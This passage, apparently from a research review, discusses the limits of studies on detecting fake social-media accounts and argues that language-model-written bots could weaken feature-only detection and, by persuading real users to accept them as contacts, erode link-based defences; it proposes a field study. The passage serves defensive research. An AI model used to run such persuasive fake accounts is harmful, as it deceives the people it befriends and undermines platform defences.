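The Facebook studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they do not show how these defences perform against accounts whose profiles, posts and conversations come from current language models. The 2025 price data measure the cost of verifying an account but not what the account does afterwards. Yang, Zeng and colleagues' 2025 simulation includes artificially generated bots, but it uses numerical account features and does not test whether real people would accept such bots as contacts.

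Language models should weaken feature-only checks most, because they make varied and plausible text easy to produce. Their effect on link-based detection depends on whether genuine users accept language-model bots more often than older ones. If they don't, needing a user's consent to form a link remains a useful barrier. But if the bots can win people over in conversation, they will gain genuine neighbours even in networks where an operator cannot create links alone. A field study could compare how often people accept or follow back the two kinds of account, and test whether people who reject older fakes also reject the new ones.
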